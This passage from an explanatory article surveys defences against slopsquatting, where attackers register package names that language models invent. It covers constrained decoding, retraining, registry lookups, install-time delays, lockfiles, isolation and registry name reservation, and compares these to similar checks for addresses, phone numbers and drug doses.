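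PackMonitor used a list of 706,618 PyPI names. In tests on five small open models, it reduced the share of recommended packages that were invented from between 3.3 and 8.4 percent to zero. Answers took 7 to 28 percent longer, an increase of at most about 0.6 seconds.

But a package name can exist and still be wrong for the task. Once the model has written "google-", it can't go back and write "protobuf", so it has to finish with a real name that begins with "google-", which may belong to an unrelated package. The tests checked only whether the names existed. The models' scores on a standard coding test didn't change, but that test consists of writing short, self-contained functions, which rarely need an install command.

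PackMonitor also needs access to the model's token scores, so the company running a closed model would have to add it. Its tests covered only pip install commands in chat answers, not coding agents or the files that list a project's packages.

Another approach is to train the model to stop inventing package names. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, had two models write code and checked each package they named against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then made the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the model's other text close to the original. The researchers reworded the prompts and repeated the process so that the models wouldn't just memorize answers to particular prompts.

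Invented names fell from 21.2 to 2.6 percent of package mentions for the smaller model and from 27.8 to 6.1 percent for the larger one. The larger model's average coding score fell by about four points, while the smaller one's rose slightly. According to *PackMonitor*, an earlier attempt at retraining cut one model's score on a coding test much further, from 72.6 to 45.7 percent.

The results may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks, because the 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 used in training. The method also treats the registry as the source of truth, so if an attacker has already registered google-protobuf, training will teach the model to recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and advise checking the copy of the registry for such names before training.

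### Looking up the finished answer

A program can also extract the package names from a finished answer and look them up. If the answer names google-protobuf and PyPI has no such package, the program can withhold the command or ask the model to try again. This works with any model, but extracting the names accurately is difficult. Raj and Sahu built a system that retried when it found a suspicious name and gave up if the retries kept failing. An early version gave up on 55 of 70 prompts, partly because it mistook ordinary words such as "github" for packages. After they fixed this and added a table of packages whose import names differ from their registry names, it gave up on 86 of 300.

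Checking whether a package exists catches a name invented by an AI model only until someone registers that name. In June and July 2025, spammers used more than 250 accounts to publish 1,525 empty projects on PyPI, all of which would have passed this check. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) reports that administrators learned of the problem from a user whose AI model had recommended a project that did not exist. They removed the projects and stopped accepting new registrations from the spammers' email provider, which also blocked the provider's legitimate users.

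The result of a lookup can also go out of date. If the assistant writes google-protobuf into a project's instructions, an attacker may register the name before anyone follows them, so software needs to check the name again at installation.

### During installation

The strictest check at this stage is an approved list. The package manager (the program that installs packages) rejects any package that a reviewer has not approved. Linux distributions have long worked in a similar way. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) explains that new software reaches Fedora's users only after a review, whereas anyone can publish a package to PyPI and make it available worldwide in seconds. An approved list would block google-protobuf whether or not an attacker had registered it, but developers who need a new package have to wait for a reviewer, who can also make mistakes.

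A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a digital fingerprint of each file. If a file later changes, the package manager can refuse it. *package manager trends* (2026) reports that pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, now treats a mismatched fingerprint as an error that stops the installation. Most projects otherwise accept compatible new versions automatically, as *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) notes, so a malicious update can spread quickly. But a lockfile doesn't protect the first installation. If the developer installs an attacker's google-protobuf, the lockfile will record the malicious package, and every colleague who installs from it will get the same one.

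Many package managers can now refuse packages that were published too recently. Since version 11, pnpm has required packages to be at least a day old by default. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* argues that people usually detect malware quickly, so a day's delay will most likely avoid it. *Package managers need to cool down* supports a longer delay, citing William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had less than a week to reach victims.

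Those attacks mostly compromised packages that people already used, so many users and security companies could notice. An invented package may have almost no users, and an attacker can publish it and wait out the delay. Socket reports that critics call the delay "security theater" for this reason. A delay still gives scanners time to find crude malware, so that criticism goes too far, but the evidence from compromised packages probably overstates how well a delay would work against slopsquatting.

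A delay can also hold back urgent security fixes, so some tools exempt them. One is Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages and now waits three days by default. A delay that covers only updates doesn't protect a developer who is adding a package for the first time. The setting can also fail without warning. *package manager trends* reports that an old version of pnpm ignored the minimum age during one attack, and that newer versions of npm and pnpm report an error if they don't recognize a setting.

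Package managers can also consult reputation data, such as lists of known malware. Composer, which installs PHP packages, now does this by default. These lists include only malware that somebody has already reported. Other signs of reputation are easier to fake. The number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link supplied 82 percent of the signal in Raj and Sahu's classifier, and an attacker can easily add a link.

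### When the code runs

The last chance to prevent harm is to restrict what a malicious package can do. Packages can include scripts that run during installation, before the developer has used any of their code. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12 no longer runs these scripts unless the user allows them. However, the package's other code can still run when the developer's program loads it.

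The developer or agent can install and run the package in an isolated environment that has no passwords, no access to personal files and only the network connections it needs. It is best to isolate the package manager too. *package manager trends* found that in 14 of 16 weeks, at least one packaging tool fixed a flaw that could let a package write files outside its own folder.

Isolation doesn't depend on recognizing the package as malicious, so it is the most useful protection against a patient attacker. But a program that handles customers' data needs access to that data, and malware inside the program has the same access. An agent that can grant itself more permissions can also undo the isolation, so someone else has to control the agent's permissions.

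The table shows how each check would treat google-protobuf before and after an attacker registered it:

| Check | Nobody has registered it | Attacker registered it yesterday | Attacker registered it last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the model to a week-old list | Blocks it | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Looking up the name now | Blocks it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Approved list | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it unless a reviewer approved it |
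| Lockfile, on first installation | Installation fails anyway | Allows it | Allows it |
| Seven-day minimum age | Installation fails anyway | Blocks it | Allows it |
| List of known malware | Installation fails anyway | Blocks it only if reported | Blocks it only if reported |
| Isolation | Nothing to run | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

An out-of-date package list has the advantage of leaving out an attacker's recent registrations. But it also leaves out genuine new packages, so its maintainer has to choose between the two risks.

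### What registries can do

Registries can protect all of their users by preventing attackers from claiming certain names. A discussion of *PEP 752*, a proposal for reserving groups of names on PyPI, lists the reasons PyPI may refuse a new project. Its name may match one of Python's built-in modules, resemble an existing project's name too closely, or be on the administrators' list of prohibited names. That list includes requirements.txt, which people often type by mistake when they mean to install the packages listed in a file of that name. If Google could reserve all names beginning with "google-", outsiders could not publish google-protobuf.

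Registries can't prohibit every name a model might invent without refusing many legitimate projects, but prohibiting a short list of names could remove much of the opportunity for attackers to register them. The 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented made up about 42 percent of all mentions of invented names. The list would need updating as models change. npm already uses placeholders to protect the names of some packages it has removed as malware.

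Volunteers have tried reserving names themselves. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a developer describes registering likely names beginning with "mcp-", a prefix common among tools for AI agents. Others replied that this broke PyPI's rules and that the administrators should prohibit the names instead. One pointed out that the volunteers would have to decide which legitimate projects could use the names, and that an attacker might persuade the volunteers to hand one over. These are good objections. A registry has the same problem, but it at least has established rules and staff.

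Since July 2026, npm has also scanned new packages for malware before anyone can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says this usually takes about five minutes, after which npm may publish the package, block it or hold it for human review. Some legitimate security tools resemble malware, so their developers must declare what the tools do and may face further review. The scan can catch a malicious google-protobuf no matter how long the attacker waits, but only if the scanner recognizes the code as malicious.

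### Asking a second model

Having another model check the answer can help, but less than one might expect. When *PackMonitor* asked five models to check and correct their own answers, the rate of invented names fell for all five, but only by 10 to 40 percent.

Raj and Sahu gave a larger Llama model 85 requests that a smaller one had failed on. The larger model failed on 71 of them, or about 84 percent. They recommend using a model from a different family but didn't test one, so the figure doesn't show how much that would help. Some of the failures may also have been false alarms by their detector.

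Two models can agree on a wrong package name because they learned it from the same tutorials. Suppose a model suggests 1,000 packages, of which 50 are invented, and a second model approves all 950 real ones. If the second model also approves 10 of the invented ones, about 1 percent of the approved names are invented, down from 5 percent. If it has learned many of the same mistakes and approves 40, the share is still about 4 percent.

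A second model that searches the registry can do better, but then the useful evidence comes from the registry. Models may be more helpful with questions that require more than a registry lookup, such as whether protobuf is the right package for the task.

### Addresses, phone numbers, roads and doses

Official domain records could be used to check web addresses, as a registry is used to check packages. If a bank published a list of its domains, an assistant could refuse to give any other address as its login page. Without such a list, Unit 42 compares a domain's registration date, owner and technical details with those of the brand's known sites. It also watches for new registrations of domains that models have invented, which lists of known malicious sites would miss. Ownership records are less reliable than a published list because owners can hide their identity and companies sometimes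 use outside providers. The check has to happen before an agent opens the page.

One rule would let an assistant give a company's customer service number only if it came from the company's own site or from a directory that had verified it. Finding the number on several other websites wouldn't count, since a fraudster can plant it on all of them. This rule would have blocked the false cruise line number, provided the directory was accurate. But many small businesses have no verified listing, and a genuine number can go out of date, as happened with the disconnected number on the travelers' airline tickets.

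Navigation services need a rule for handling unconfirmed reports of closures. They could route drivers away from a bridge as soon as a resident reports that it has collapsed, and restore the route if an inspection shows that the bridge is safe. A false report would then send drivers on a detour, while ignoring a true one could kill someone. Residents who want less traffic might abuse such a rule, so the operator would still need to investigate promptly. Official records wouldn't always settle the matter, since some bridges, like the one over Snow Creek, are maintained by neither state nor local officials.

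Prescribing software can refuse a dose above a fixed limit instead of showing an alert that a busy doctor may dismiss. If the limit for a drug is 2 milligrams, this stops a doctor who writes 5 instead of 0.5. It doesn't stop one who writes 1.5, or who prescribes a normal dose of the wrong drug. Some patients need unusually high doses, so the software must allow exceptions, perhaps with a pharmacist's approval. The check then depends on the pharmacist's attention, and it does little if pharmacists approve every request automatically.

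All of these checks need a record that is more reliable than the answer. Spracklen and colleagues limit their method to fields where software can check whether an answer is valid, such as package registries, bibliographic databases and formal proofs. A legal database can show that a court decision exists, but someone still has to read the decision to see whether it supports the argument. No database records whether a new mark on a patient's scan is an aneurysm, or whether a mountain path is safe for a particular hiker today. Checking those answers requires a person who knows the subject and has time to examine the case.
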